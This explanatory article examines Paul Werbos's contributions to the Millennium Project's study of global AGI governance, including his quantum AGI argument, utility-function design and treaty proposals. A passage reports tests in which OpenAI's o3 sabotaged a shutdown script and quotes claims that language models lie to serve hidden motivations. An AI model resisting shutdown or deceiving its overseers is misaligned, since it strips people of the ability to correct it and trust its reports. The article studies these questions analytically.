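# Paul Werbos and the Millennium Project's study of global AGI governance

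## Werbos, the Millennium Project and his part in its AGI study

Paul Werbos is an American mathematician and machine learning researcher who helped develop backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. He worked for 27 years as a program director at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and retired in 2015. In 2023 he took part in a study by the Millennium Project, a think tank in Washington, of how the world should govern artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is, roughly, AI that can handle many kinds of new problems at least as well as people can. Werbos was one of the study's 55 experts and a member of its nine-person AGI team.

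### Backpropagation, value functions and the NSF

Backpropagation calculates how much each part of a neural network contributes to the network's errors. A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units, and each link between units has an adjustable number called a weight. A programmer feeds in an example, measures the error at the output, and then applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the output back to the input. This gives the derivative of the error with respect to every weight. Each weight then changes slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the process repeats over many examples. One backward pass takes about as much computing as one forward run, within a small factor, so the method still works for networks with billions of weights.

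Werbos described backpropagation in his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis. His 1994 book *The Roots of Backpropagation* contains the thesis, according to the encyclopedia entry *Paul Werbos*. Accounts differ slightly on how much credit he deserves. Robert J. Marks, who interviewed him for Mind Matters' *The National Science Foundation and Advancement in Artificial* (2022), introduced the thesis as the first description of training by backpropagation. IEEE (2022), the engineers' professional body, worded its account more carefully. It gave him its Frank Rosenblatt Award for "development of backpropagation" and counted him among the first researchers to see the power of such learning techniques.

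The same award citation mentions reinforcement learning, and this part of his work bears more directly on what he later told the Millennium Project. In reinforcement learning a system has no correct answers to copy. It tries actions, receives a score, and has to find behaviour that raises the score over time. Werbos keeps two quantities apart. The utility function, U, is the measure of success that the designer builds the system to maximise. The value function, J, is the long-run total of U that the system can expect from a given situation. In chess, U might be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, while J gives a number to every position on the way, so that a player can tell a good move from a bad one long before the game ends. Dynamic programming links the two:

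$$J(x) = \max_a \big( U(x,a) + \mathbb{E}[J(x')] \big)$$

Here x is the present situation, a is an action, x′ is the situation that follows, and 𝔼 is the average over everything that might happen next. Versions for tasks without an end also discount the future. An exact solution needs a value for every possible situation, and the number of situations grows very quickly as variables are added. Approximate dynamic programming avoids this by training a function, often a neural network, to estimate J. Werbos's "quantum AGI", which he urged on the study in 2023, extends this framework to quantum hardware.

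Werbos worked in applied forecasting before he joined the NSF. According to the National Space Society, he developed official econometric models in the 1980s, two of them with backpropagation. In *Response Submitted to NSF/TIP request for guidance on new roadmap* (2023), Werbos dates his time at the NSF from 1988 to 2015. He oversaw the agency's program in neural networks and machine learning. From 2007 he also ran a funding activity in quantum technology and sat on the committee that coordinated quantum information research across federal agencies, so he had worked in the field professionally before his later interest in quantum computing.

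The grant he cites most went to Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun through a cross-disciplinary initiative known as COPN. Werbos recalls that he "personally pushed" it through the system against friction and inertia, and the biography *Paul Werbos* on tosavetheworld.ca traces the deep learning revolution to that award. As evidence, Werbos cites a talk by Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who by his account dismissed deep learning until he saw the grant's results. The grant may well have mattered a good deal, but faster graphics chips and much larger datasets also drove the revival of neural networks, so it is hard to say how much one award added.

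Werbos has also been president of the International Neural Network Society, which gave him its Hebb Award in 2011. These credentials are in learning systems. He has less background in treaties and international institutions, the other half of the study's subject, where his experience consists of his time at the NSF, some interagency work, and a Senate fellowship in 2009.

### The Millennium Project and Jerome Glenn

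The Millennium Project does futures research. It gathers expert judgement about what might happen and uses it to produce surveys, scenarios and strategies. It began in 1996 under the American Council for the United Nations University and became independent in 2009. It works through "nodes", groups of institutions and individuals in particular countries or regions, and had more than 70 of them by 2026. It is best known for its *State of the Future* report series. It is a private non-profit with many contacts in the UN system but no formal authority there.

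Jerome Glenn co-founded the project and runs it. According to The Millennium Project's *Jerome C. Glenn*, he headed the American Council for the United Nations University from 1988 to 2007 and has degrees in philosophy and in social science teaching with a focus on futures. The project is small given how large its subjects are. Glenn (2021) told a prospective funder in *SFF Org funding long form* that its yearly budgets had ranged from nearly $1 million down to $50,000 the year before, when all the staff were volunteers.

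Werbos was involved with the project before he retired. A biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page, from his NSF years, lists him as a member of the Planning Committee of the "ACUNU Millennium Project". The initials refer to the American Council, so he had probably joined before the project became independent in 2009. The committee had about sixty members in 2021, most of them heads of nodes.

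Werbos became more active in the project after 2015. In June 2023 he wrote that he had been "working more intensely" with it since leaving the NSF, and he listed several threats to human survival as his reasons. The first was the combination of the internet, AGI and the Internet of Things (physical devices, from meters to vehicles, that people can sense or control online). Climate change and the misuse of nuclear technology and biotechnology followed. He also described substantial discussions, through the Millennium Project, with UN officials and "with the Chinese" about new bodies to deal with these risks. This is his account alone, and it does not identify the people he met.

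### The study and its terms

Glenn had planned a larger study. In April 2021 he asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term prospects, for $1,076,250 over two years. This would pay for 25 interviews, two rounds of an expert survey and fifteen scenarios, with three outcomes for each of five governance models. According to The Millennium Project's *First steps for Artificial General Intelligence governance study have begun* (2022), the work began in December 2022 with an "unsolicited small grant" from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, and a contract for Glenn to write a paper on AGI for the European Commission.

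The study ran in three phases. Phase 1 collected expert views on 22 questions, and The Millennium Project's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023) announced the results on 22 August 2023. Phase 2 put possible regulations and governance models to a wider group in a Real-Time Delphi, open from 15 November to 31 December 2023. A traditional Delphi survey goes in rounds, with each questionnaire based on the answers to the last. In the real-time form, participants can return as often as they like, read one another's comments and revise their answers until the deadline. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 of them answered at least one question. For Phase 3, which The Millennium Project (2024) announced in July 2024, five authors each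 wrote a scenario of AGI governance up to 2035. The Millennium Project (2026) released all three phases as a single 169-page report on 15 August 2026.

The Millennium Project's Phase 1 report, *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), defines the study's terms. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) is today's AI, which has limited purposes. AGI is a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code, and act autonomously on novel and complex problems, with strategies "similar to or better than what humans could do". Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AGI that has become independent of humans. It develops its own goals without human understanding, awareness or control, and keeps extending its intelligence and reach beyond those of humanity as a whole.

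Unlike many definitions of AGI, the Millennium Project's requires self-modification as well as performance, so a system that matched people at every task but could not rewrite its own code would not qualify. The Phase 2 report gives the example of a system that receives an objective, queries data sources, telephones people, and rewrites its code to gain whatever capability it lacks. The definition of ASI includes the loss of human control, so a superintelligence that people controlled would not count as ASI. The project classes generative AI as narrow, which stretches the term when applied to a chatbot that answers questions, writes code and summarises reports. As late as August 2026, it was still describing a transition from "today's narrow AI".

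### How Phase 1 gathered its views

The Millennium Project says an "AGI Steering Committee" produced the 22 questions and chose 55 "experts and thought leaders" from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Canada, the European Union and Russia. The questions cover how AGI might emerge, what values it should have, how governments could regulate it, and how anyone could enforce the rules. The Future of Life Institute and the Dubai Future Foundation paid for the phase. The list of participants gives the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation for two of the 55, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn.

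The experts named include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Some experts gave interviews or sent written answers, but for many others the project's staff collected statements that were already online. The entry for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reads "via YouTube and OpenAI Blog". In a June 2023 update, the Millennium Project put the share of interviews at about half. Glenn's slides for a November meeting, in The Millennium Project (2023), list about 25 people as interviewed and another 30 as "documented". The 2026 press release describes these as "interviews with 55 leading AI thinkers", which is wrong according to the project's own earlier figures.

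Respondents chose which questions to answer. Six of the 55 are anonymous. The report's answers to the question about arms races include a passage from ChatGPT, which is not on the list of experts.

Glenn's team wanted to raise the issues before a larger survey, and gathering a wide range of views is reasonable for that purpose. But the 55 were not a sample of AI researchers, so a count of their opinions would not show what the field thinks. They also did not deliberate as a panel. Phase 1 did not require Hinton or Russell to reply to Werbos, or Werbos to them, and there was no vote at the end. The project itself distilled the "key findings" in the August 2023 press release, such as a possible need for military enforcement powers, from the material. The strength of an argument in the report therefore depends on the case its author made, and appearing alongside the other contributions does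 not add to it.

### Werbos's role, phase by phase

Werbos was involved at the planning stage. In the April 2021 application, Glenn listed him on an eight-person "Initial Steering Committee" with Ben Goertzel of the AI network SingularityNET, Irakli Beridze of the UN's crime and justice research institute and others. By 2023, only Glenn, Werbos and Zhouying Jin of the Beijing Academy of Soft Technology remained from that committee on the nine-person "AGI Team" listed at the back of the Phase 1 report. Goertzel, Beridze and the novelist Karl Schroeder had moved to the list of experts.

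Werbos is on both lists, as number 52 of the 55 experts and as a team member, where he is listed as a retired NSF program director and member of the Planning Committee. No other team member appears by name among the experts. This is not improper, and the report prints both lists openly, but his inclusion among the experts is weaker evidence of outside interest in his ideas than if he had no tie to the project.

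It is not known whether Werbos wrote any of the questions. The Millennium Project does not name the members of the 2023 steering committee or say who drafted what. Glenn's 2021 application included sample questions for the committee to review and edit, and several survive almost word for word. One concerns how a governance model can correct undesirable action "unanticipated in utility functions". That phrase would come as naturally to many other people in AI as to Werbos, so it is no basis for crediting him with the question.

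Werbos certainly contributed answers to the study's questions. In his answer to the first, on the path from today's AI to AGI, he argues that humanity will need quantum AGI to make good enough decisions to survive.

There is little record of Werbos's part in the study after Phase 1. He is not in the printed list of Phase 2 participants, but neither are his AGI team colleagues Amara Angelica, Elizabeth Florescu, Mariana Todorova and David Wood. People who helped to run the survey may not have filled it in, so his absence is weak evidence about whether he worked on it. The Millennium Project states that its research team used the Phase 1 views, which would include his, to create Phase 2, but nearly all the comments in the Phase 2 report are unsigned and none carries his name.

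The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* names Goertzel, Todorova, Wood, Glenn and José Cordeiro as the five scenario authors. Four of them came from the 2023 team, and Werbos is not among the five. He is also absent from the expert panel on AGI that Glenn later chaired for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, whose members included Bengio, Russell, Tallinn and Todorova. However, the Millennium Project's *AGI Background*, a briefing sheet from June 2024, still lists him on the Planning Committee.

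## Werbos's case for quantum AGI and built-in values

Werbos set out his case in short answers to the study's questions on the path to AGI, on how to keep it safe, and on AGI rights. He did not number his steps, but his answers in The Millennium Project's Phase 1 report come down to five premises:

1. AI, new hardware and the Internet of Things together form a system more complicated, and more sensitive to small decisions, than any that humanity has survived.
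2. Systems that go through such changes tend to collapse. Werbos cites Robert May's book *Stability and Complexity in Model Ecosystems*, in which, he says, most cases ended in species extinction.
3. Finding a safe path is a "needle in a haystack" or "minefield" problem, because the value function J does not rise smoothly towards good outcomes.
4. Only a much higher level of collective intelligence offers hope, and humanity can reach it only with quantum AGI. Inaction and uncontrolled market competition offer less.
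5. The result depends on the system's utility function U, on the rules for its dealings with humans and other living things, and on conflict-of-interest rules inside it. Values that exist only in laws and wishes do nothing until engineers turn them into architecture and algorithms.

Werbos concludes that humanity should build quantum AGI, although he grants that this "entails serious risks".

### Complexity and collapse

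The claim about complexity is plausible but hard to check. Once software controls meters, vehicles and factories, its errors can do physical damage and spread faster than people can react. But Werbos doesn't measure how sensitive the system is, and humanity has already survived at least one system in which small decisions mattered enormously. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. A different judgement might have led to nuclear war. The system Werbos describes involves far more decisions, and machines make many of them, so he may be right that it is worse, but he has not shown it.

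His evidence for collapse comes from ecology. Robert May, an Australian physicist who moved into the field, asked in the early 1970s whether ecosystems with more species and more links are more stable, as many ecologists then believed. His model has S species near an equilibrium. Left alone, each species returns to its equilibrium level at a rate of 1. Each species affects any other with probability C, and the strength of each effect is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For large S, the system is almost certainly stable when

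$$\sigma\sqrt{SC} < 1$$

and almost certainly unstable when the left side is above 1. The left side measures how strongly the random links can amplify a disturbance, and the 1 is the rate at which each species damps its own. With σ = 0.3 and C = 0.1, a system of 100 species scores 0.95 and is stable. A system of 400 species scores 1.90 and is unstable. The line falls at about 111 species.

Adding devices to a network and linking them more densely also pushes it toward instability, so May's result lends some support to Werbos's general worry, but not to what he says about extinction. May's criterion concerns local stability, meaning whether a system returns to its equilibrium after a small disturbance. An unstable system may lose species, but it may also settle at a different equilibrium or keep fluctuating with every species still alive.

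The model also assumes that the links are random. The 400-species system becomes stable again if C falls below about 0.028, and May noted that grouping species into blocks can help stabilize a system. Engineers can do something similar with firewalls and circuit breakers. Werbos gives no estimate of σ or C for the Internet of Things, so the formula cannot be used to predict whether it is stable.

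### Minefields and haystacks

If J, the expected long-run total of U, rises steadily towards the best outcome, small improvements will eventually reach it. Suppose instead that the present situation has a J of 5, every nearby change lowers it to 2, and some distant option has a J of 9. A decision-maker who accepts only small improvements stays at 5. Mathematicians call such problems nonconvex.

In a blog post, *Artificial General Intelligence AGI* (2023), Werbos explains why he compares human survival to both a minefield and a haystack. He thinks it is like a minefield because most of the paths ahead end in sudden death, and like a haystack because good possibilities exist but people may miss them.

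Werbos had worked on this kind of problem for years. *Brain-Like Stochastic Search* (Werbos, 2010) used the board game Go as an example. Ordinary control methods can easily guide a hand to place a stone on a chosen point. Choosing the point is much harder, because the board has 361 of them and a player cannot find the best one by making small adjustments to a stone's position.

Survival probably is nonconvex in this sense, because some mistakes are irreversible and a policy halfway between two good ones can be worse than either. Faster search helps to find a needle in a haystack, provided that the searcher can recognise the needle, but the hard part of crossing a minefield is knowing where the mines are. A machine that compares a million policies needs a model of the world to predict which of them end in disaster, and searching faster does not correct errors in that model.

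Werbos has a partial reply because he expects quantum hardware to improve prediction too. A network learns to predict by minimising its errors, and the hardware is designed for minimisation. This could produce a better model from the same data, but it would not provide data about catastrophes that have never happened.

### What Werbos means by quantum AGI

Werbos defines AGI differently from the study, which requires an AGI to be able to edit its own code. His AGI is a universal learning machine that takes in some measure U and learns the strategy that maximises U's expected future value. In practice he divides it into three abilities: making decisions, predicting the world, and finding the minimum of a mathematical function. He calls the first RLADP, for reinforcement learning and approximate dynamic programming. Quantum AGI improves all three by using quantum hardware to find the minimum.

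He has in mind hardware that uses a form of quantum annealing. Engineers set up a physical system in which each possible answer has a corresponding energy, and the best answer has the lowest. The system then settles towards low energy. A classical system can get stuck in a shallow energy valley, but a quantum system can sometimes tunnel through the barrier to a deeper one. This might help on problems with many such valleys, but according to *When Does Quantum Annealing Outperform Classical Methods?* (2026), it is very hard to measure how much tunnelling occurs in practical machines.

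Werbos's own version is "thermal quantum annealing". In *Seeing the Sky* (2026), he describes it as true physical annealing over continuous variables and distinguishes it from two better-known designs. One is the universal quantum computer of the physicist David Deutsch, which underlies most current research. The other is the annealer sold by the Canadian company D-Wave, which he considers a great advance with a serious flaw. In *announcing tqua true quantum annealing* (2021), Werbos listed Deutsch's machine as the first of five stages of quantum technology and quantum annealing as the third.

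Werbos explains the flaw he sees in D-Wave's approach with Schrödinger's cat, the imaginary animal that is both alive and dead until someone looks. He suggests that a million such cats working in parallel would search a million haystacks a million times faster than one cat. In his view, D-Wave has paid for this ability to search in parallel but restricts its use.

The metaphor overstates what a quantum computer can do. The computer can hold a million options in superposition, but a measurement returns only one of them, and it returns a random one unless earlier steps have made the right one more likely. Grover's algorithm, which is not Werbos's design, shows one way to do this. Suppose that exactly one of a million unordered options is right and that a test can recognise it. A classical search needs about 500,000 tries on average. Grover's algorithm starts with every option at an amplitude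 of 1/1,000. Probability is the square of amplitude, so each option has a one-in-a-million chance of being measured. Each step applies the test once and raises the amplitude of the right option, at first by about 2/1,000. After about 785 steps, a measurement almost certainly returns the right option.

That is roughly 640 times fewer tries, a very large gain but far short of a millionfold one. Theorists have proved that no quantum method, including those run on analog machines, can do fundamentally better when the options have no structure to exploit. Even with this gain, Grover's algorithm would still need nearly 10¹⁵ steps to search the roughly 10³⁰ versions of a plan made up of 100 yes-or-no decisions. To beat these figures, a quantum annealer would have to exploit some pattern in the problem, which classical programs also do.

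D-Wave's processors grew from 512 qubits in 2013 to more than 4,400, according to *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Annealing for Protein Side-Chain Optimization* (2026), but their practical advantage seems limited to a narrow class of problems. A survey of applications in *A fidelity metric for quantum annealing* (2026) showed that the overwhelming majority of studies found current annealers could not yet compete with the best classical heuristics. The review *Quantum Annealing* (2026) is somewhat more favourable, citing studies in which annealers, often working with classical software, matched leading methods on certain structured tasks, but it finds no evidence of a universal advantage on real-world optimisation.

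Werbos could fairly object that most of this evidence concerns cats on a leash. For his own design he cites papers from IBM, Japan and elsewhere, which he says demonstrate the advantage in "relevant special cases". Neither his 2023 post nor his 2026 abstract, subtitled "New Quantum Hardware Offers Millions-Fold More Power", gives a benchmark comparing a complete thermal quantum annealer with good classical software. In *life or death gaps between real science* (2023) he wrote that a pending patent disclosure contained the full technical details of one extension, which would anneal physical plants such as a large laser. By April 2026, in *Dialogue with world's smartest LLM on what will decide on human extinction* (2026), he reported that the patent's five central claims had been granted, including quantum RLADP. Patent examiners do not normally require a working machine.

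Other kinds of quantum computer have made clearer progress. IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, from July 2026, presents three papers in which quantum machines went beyond leading classical methods. Greene (2026) reported in *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* that the company had challenged others to prove it wrong. The tasks were sampling from quantum circuits and simulating physical systems, so the results provide little evidence about whether a quantum machine could choose better policies.

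### Whether survival needs quantum hardware

Ben Goertzel, the head of SingularityNET, disagreed with Werbos on this point in the same Phase 1 report. He expected quantum computing to make AI much smarter, but thought that superhuman AI could come without it. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026), the physicist Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven, the founder of Google's quantum AI laboratory, expect advanced AI to draw on quantum computing for tasks such as precise sensing and the simulation of nature. Their position fits Goertzel's as well as Werbos's, because quantum computing can be very useful for those tasks without being humanity's only hope.

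AI on conventional chips has improved enormously since Werbos gave his answer in 2023, which favours Goertzel. Classical hardware had already proved sufficient for Werbos's own example, Go, in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. One of AlphaGo's neural networks proposed promising moves, much like the "Option Nets" that Werbos had sketched in his paper on search, and a tree search compared them. AlphaGo could win with good moves rather than the perfect move among all possible games, and it used what it had learned to guide its search.

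Werbos once made a similar point about brains in *Using ADP to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence*. Replying to the objection that an optimising brain would get stuck, he agreed that everyone is in a rut "to some degree". He added that methods guaranteed to find the global optimum need astronomical time on realistic problems, and that brains do the best they can with limited resources. If so, it is unclear why a civilisation could not also do well enough with approximate methods.

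His answer is that survival is harder than anything these systems have managed. In the April 2026 post he praised the Chinese language model DeepSeek, along with DeepMind's system, as far more "truly intelligent" than other language models he had seen, but maintained that no available decision system could handle "that degree of nonconvexity". His position is consistent, but he does not say how to measure the degree of nonconvexity, so it is hard to see what classical AI would have to achieve to change his mind. Progress on ordinary hardware therefore weakens but does not quite refute the claim that only quantum machines can supply the necessary intelligence. It also strengthens his first premise, since more capable systems now act through the same networks.

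Werbos also considers too few alternatives. He compares quantum AGI with standing still "like a frozen deer" and with market competition that ends in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing course alone, even if another outcome would be better for everyone. Other contributors to the Phase 1 report proposed further options. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted AI developers to stop, and an anonymous former OECD expert wanted governments to be able to enforce a long pause. Stuart Russell would restrict AI to forms that can be proved permanently safe. These options may be unrealistic, but Werbos would need to show that they offer less hope than hardware that nobody has yet demonstrated at scale.

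### Putting values into the machine

The fifth premise does not depend on quantum hardware, and it is the strongest part of the case. Werbos wants U to be a cardinal utility function, which measures how much better one outcome is than another as well as which is better. In his example, getting nothing has a value of 0 and getting steak has a value of 1. Someone who prefers a certain hamburger to a coin flip between the two must value the hamburger at more than 0.5. A system that handles risk needs such values because it constantly has to weigh safe options against gambles.

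Choosing the numbers in Werbos's equation for J is a moral decision, even when it looks technical. The equation includes an interest rate, r, which makes later benefits count for less. A benefit a century away counts for less than one hundredth of the same benefit today at 5 per cent a year, but more than a third at 1 per cent. A machine built to protect humanity could behave differently under the two rates, and a law requiring it to "respect future generations" would not settle which to use. Translating values into algorithms involves making such choices, and Werbos compares values without this translation to happy faces on the skin of a killer drone.

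The comparison is a little unfair to law. A legal penalty can lead a company to redesign its product, and Werbos wanted treaties as well as better machines. But other contributors shared his basic point. Francesca Rossi of IBM argued for embedding values in an AI system's capabilities from the start, instead of filtering its behaviour afterwards.

Werbos's conflict-of-interest rules apply the same idea to the parts of a system. One part might propose actions while another scores them. If the first can influence its score, as a company can by paying its own auditor, it may learn to raise that score instead of doing the job. Werbos wants "deep precise" rules on how payment and feedback flow, though he doesn't state any in his answers. He also considers conflicts of interest a root cause of humanity's poor response to climate change and new weapons. This fits poorly with his emphasis on search,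 because governments with opposed interests can fail to act on a good plan even after someone finds it.

Goertzel's more serious objection concerns U itself. He thought that an AGI built as a strict utility maximiser "would probably kill everyone", and he hoped that developers would give the first AGIs a broader understanding of compassion. A weak optimiser with a flawed U may do little harm, but a very strong one is more likely to find a strange option that scores well because of the flaw. Werbos suggests, as a first approximation, that U could be the probability of human survival. Taken literally, that might favour locking everyone in a bunker. He adds that the goal needs "further definition and refinement", which is the hardest part of the problem.

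Werbos did not reply to Goertzel in the study, but a later message he sent to the Millennium Project's mailing list suggests an answer. In June 2025 members of the list were discussing an essay by the law professor Nita Farahany on AI models that resisted shutdown. In one set of tests, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 runs out of 100 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown, and in 79 out of 100 when it was not. Werbos (2025), in *When AI Refuses to Die*, replied that training gives such systems a U whether or not users know what it is. He wrote that powerful language models "typically lie" because their design leads them to say whatever serves their motivations, which they rarely reveal. On this view, Goertzel cannot avoid the danger by declining to build a utility maximiser, because his system would still have a U, and nobody would have examined it.

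This is a good reply, but it assumes that a trained system pursues the U its designers used. Ray Kurzweil, another contributor to Phase 1, described "inner misalignment", in which the methods an AI learns for reaching its goal produce behaviour that nobody wanted. Werbos's own design could have this problem, since the system has to learn J and can learn it badly. Russell's proposal avoids relying on a perfect U by keeping the machine uncertain about human preferences, so that it has a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off.

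In the same message, Werbos said that designers could build systems with a real motivation to find truth and be honest about it. He saw "little chance" of humanity surviving beyond this century without such systems. He did not mention quantum computing in the message.

Juan Del Ser, of the Spanish research centre Tecnalia, told the study that quantum computing would make AI more efficient but would not affect control at all. Goertzel thought the control problem would be much the same on quantum and classical hardware. In the April 2026 exchange, DeepSeek's output asked whether quantum AGI would merely be faster or would create new alignment problems. Werbos answered that it upgrades five information technologies by handling nonconvexity. His answer was about capability and did not address Del Ser's objection about control.

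### Rights, Asimov and a wrong abbreviation

In response to the study's question about whether future AGIs should have rights, Werbos asked whether people should instead be persuading AGIs to grant rights to humans and other organic life. He also dismissed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require robots not to harm people, to obey them, and to protect themselves, in that order of priority. Werbos said that these rules "do not reflect the real technologies coming on line now", though they found support in the study's later survey.

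His reason, given in his 2025 message, is that Asimov's laws belong to what he calls the "Old AI", in which people programmed a machine's behaviour, whereas modern systems learn theirs from a measure of performance. He is right that nobody can simply type a law into a neural network's weights, but verbal rules are still more useful than he allows, because developers train language models on written principles. This training makes the models more likely to follow the principles, though not as reliably as Asimov's robots would need to.

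The printed answer on rights also contains a confusing error in its claim that AGIs will have "certificate of insurance (COI) type hard-wired rules in their design". A certificate of insurance proves that someone has insurance, which makes no sense here. Werbos almost certainly meant the "conflict of interest rules" inside the system that he mentions in his answer on initial conditions, and someone probably expanded the initials wrongly.

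The corrected answer shows a tension in his position. People would need to persuade an AGI to grant them rights only if engineers had failed to wire respect for humans into its utility function and internal rules. They would then be bargaining with a system that Werbos himself describes as a superintelligence.

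## Werbos's plan for treaties, a Security Council division and a rebuilt internet

Werbos did not want engineers alone to set the rules for such a system. In his May 2023 answers, he answered two of the study's questions together, on international cooperation and on models of governance, and called them "the very meat" of the questionnaire. He proposed that governments negotiate treaties specifying a new technical core for the internet.

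### Treaties under the Security Council

Werbos envisioned "a whole series of new agreements, with the force of treaties", similar in spirit to some past disarmament talks but more competent and open on technical details. He named no particular treaty, but nuclear arms control grew piece by piece, with a partial test ban in 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the first limits on American and Soviet missiles in 1972. A series suits a fast-changing technology because rivals can start with the few points they agree on.

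The agreements would connect to a new division under the UN Security Council for threats from the internet, AGI and the Internet of Things. The Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member and can authorise force. But each of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto such a decision. If inspectors found a forbidden AGI project in either country, its government could block any penalty.

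Werbos discussed the Security Council's limitations with host Metta Spencer, according to a summary of Project Save the World's *Episode 248 Werbos, Computers and God*. His plan has no way around the veto, though treaty drafters have found partial ones. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of another member, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Werbos proposed no inspection procedure or penalties. He reproduced the study's questions on enforcement powers and continuous audits in his post but did not answer them.

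Werbos insisted that the United States and China join from the start, because of their "unique capabilities and objective common interests". In the Phase 1 report, an anonymous former OECD expert similarly suggested setting rules first in the United States, then between the United States and China, and later everywhere. Two countries can reach agreement faster than all the world's countries together, but the others may not like the resulting rules.

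### A platform without backdoors

Werbos thought the most urgent need was a shared platform of hardware and software, with open tools to detect and prevent backdoors, which are hidden ways past a system's normal security. One famous suspected backdoor was in a random number generator that the US standards agency, NIST, approved in 2006. The generator used two fixed points on a mathematical curve. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that anyone who knew a secret number linking the points could predict the generator's output from a small sample, and so work out encryption keys made with it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and also protects US government systems, had promoted the design. NIST withdrew it in 2014.

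Reading a program's source code will not always reveal a backdoor. In 1974 a US Air Force team that examined Multics, an early secure operating system, noted that an attacker could hide one in the compiler, according to Multicians, a website on the system's history. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, so a compromised one could add a backdoor to a login program every time it translated it, even if the program's source looked clean. A malicious circuit on a chip can also compromise a computer whose software is clean, so Werbos was right to treat hardware and software together.

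In June 2023 Werbos wrote that quantum AGI would make it possible to find and prevent hardware backdoors. Some would escape even a very fast search, however. If a backdoor opens only when it receives one secret 128-bit number, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ candidates, and testing a billion a second would take about 10²² years. An ideal quantum computer running Grover's algorithm at the same speed would still need about 460 years. Inspectors would do better to study the chip's design and compare finished chips with it. They would need access to factories to do this, and only governments can grant that access.

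The platform would become the backbone of the future internet, as TCP/IP is of the present one. IP gives devices addresses and passes packets of data between networks. TCP puts the packets back in order and requests missing ones. Neither checks who is sending the data or what a program does with it, so a network could join without accepting anybody's rules about users. Werbos's backbone would also coordinate apps, provide security and recognise people, so countries would have to agree on far more before joining. Even small changes to the internet's foundations take a long time. Engineers standardised a new version of IP in the 1990s, and the old one is still widely used.

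Werbos made "recognition, registration and respect for human entities" a design requirement. Registration could help people prove that a message came from a human, but it could also help governments watch them. *If the U.S. Doesn’t Set Global Tech Standards, China Will* (2025), a polemical Wall Street Journal opinion piece in favor of American leadership in standards, describes a 2019 Chinese proposal called New IP as an internet that would attach a user's identity to every click. China shelved New IP after fierce Western opposition, and Western governments would probably view Werbos's registration rule with the same suspicion. Cryptographers can design credentials that prove someone is a registered person without revealing who, but Werbos did not specify whether he wanted that kind.

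Werbos wanted experts to write the standards through a process like that of the IEEE, with "more respect for more complexities and players". In that process, a working group drafts a standard and a larger group raises objections and votes on it, with at least 75 per cent of the votes needed for approval. He contrasted this with the 5G mobile standards, which he called "woefully insecure and dangerous" and blamed on a process that was not open enough.

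### The rainbow books and the NSA

Werbos wrote that the platform also depended on the NSA accepting the release of key aspects of "rainbow book technology" into the open domain and their inclusion in the treaty system.

The rainbow books were more than thirty US government guides to computer security from the 1980s and 1990s, with covers in different colours. According to the National Computer Security Center's *TPEP Procedures*, the Defense Department made the NSA's director responsible for computer security in January 1981, and the centre it set up that year later issued the first criteria for evaluating trusted systems. These criteria, the Orange Book, graded systems from D (minimal protection) to A1 (a design verified with formal mathematics). NIST's catalogue of the series includes a Purple Book on formal verification and a Lavender Book on trusted distribution, which means protecting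 a system from tampering during delivery. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, later replaced the series.

The government published these books, so Werbos must have meant techniques connected with them. He described the technology as "children of the work by Prof. Graham of Amherst". This was probably Robert M. Graham, who worked on the security of Multics and later taught at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Multics arranged programs in rings, with the most trusted at the centre. A program in an outer ring could reach an inner one only through approved gates. Multicians reports that nobody ever found a backdoor in the version for the Honeywell 6180 computer.

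Werbos had written systems code for Multics. In *a new top threat to energy security* (2017), he complained that no current operating system followed the Multics standards, which were "very well known at NSA". He wrote that even the most secure systems had backdoors "useful to us", and that a leak might now let adversaries use them to shut down half the American power grid. He said there were ways to close the backdoors permanently, but that there were political barriers to doing so.

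The NSA would have good reason to hesitate. Tools that close backdoors everywhere would protect American power stations, but they would also shut the agency out of foreign systems it reads. The trade might still be worthwhile because the United States relies so heavily on its networks. Werbos did not estimate the gain or the loss, or identify the techniques he wanted released, so it is hard to judge how much their release would achieve.

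### What changed in the printed report

None of this appears in The Millennium Project's Phase 1 report, where Werbos's answer differs from his blog text in several ways:

| | Werbos's blog, May 2023 | Phase 1 report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | International cooperation and models of governance | Which values should rank highest in treaties |
| Model for the talks | Past disarmament negotiations | None |
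| Strength of the agreements | "the force of treaties" | "enforcement powers" |
| Acceptance required | The NSA's, for the release of rainbow book technology | A "UN Security Agency", for full development of Quantum AGI |
| The US and China | Members from the start, for stated reasons | Members from the start, with no reasons |

In the printed version, a UN Security Agency, which does not exist, approves the development of quantum AGI. In the blog text, that development is a separate requirement that needs nobody's acceptance. The printed version also obscures the plan's most concrete political demand, that an American intelligence agency give something up. "Enforcement powers" is stronger than Werbos's own phrase, since a treaty can bind a country in law without giving anyone the means to make it comply.

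Werbos's passage on the "cybersocial contract" also moved. He wrote it in reply to a question about how governance could stay flexible, but in the report it appears under a question about options for governing the emergence of AGI.

### The cybersocial contract and who sets U

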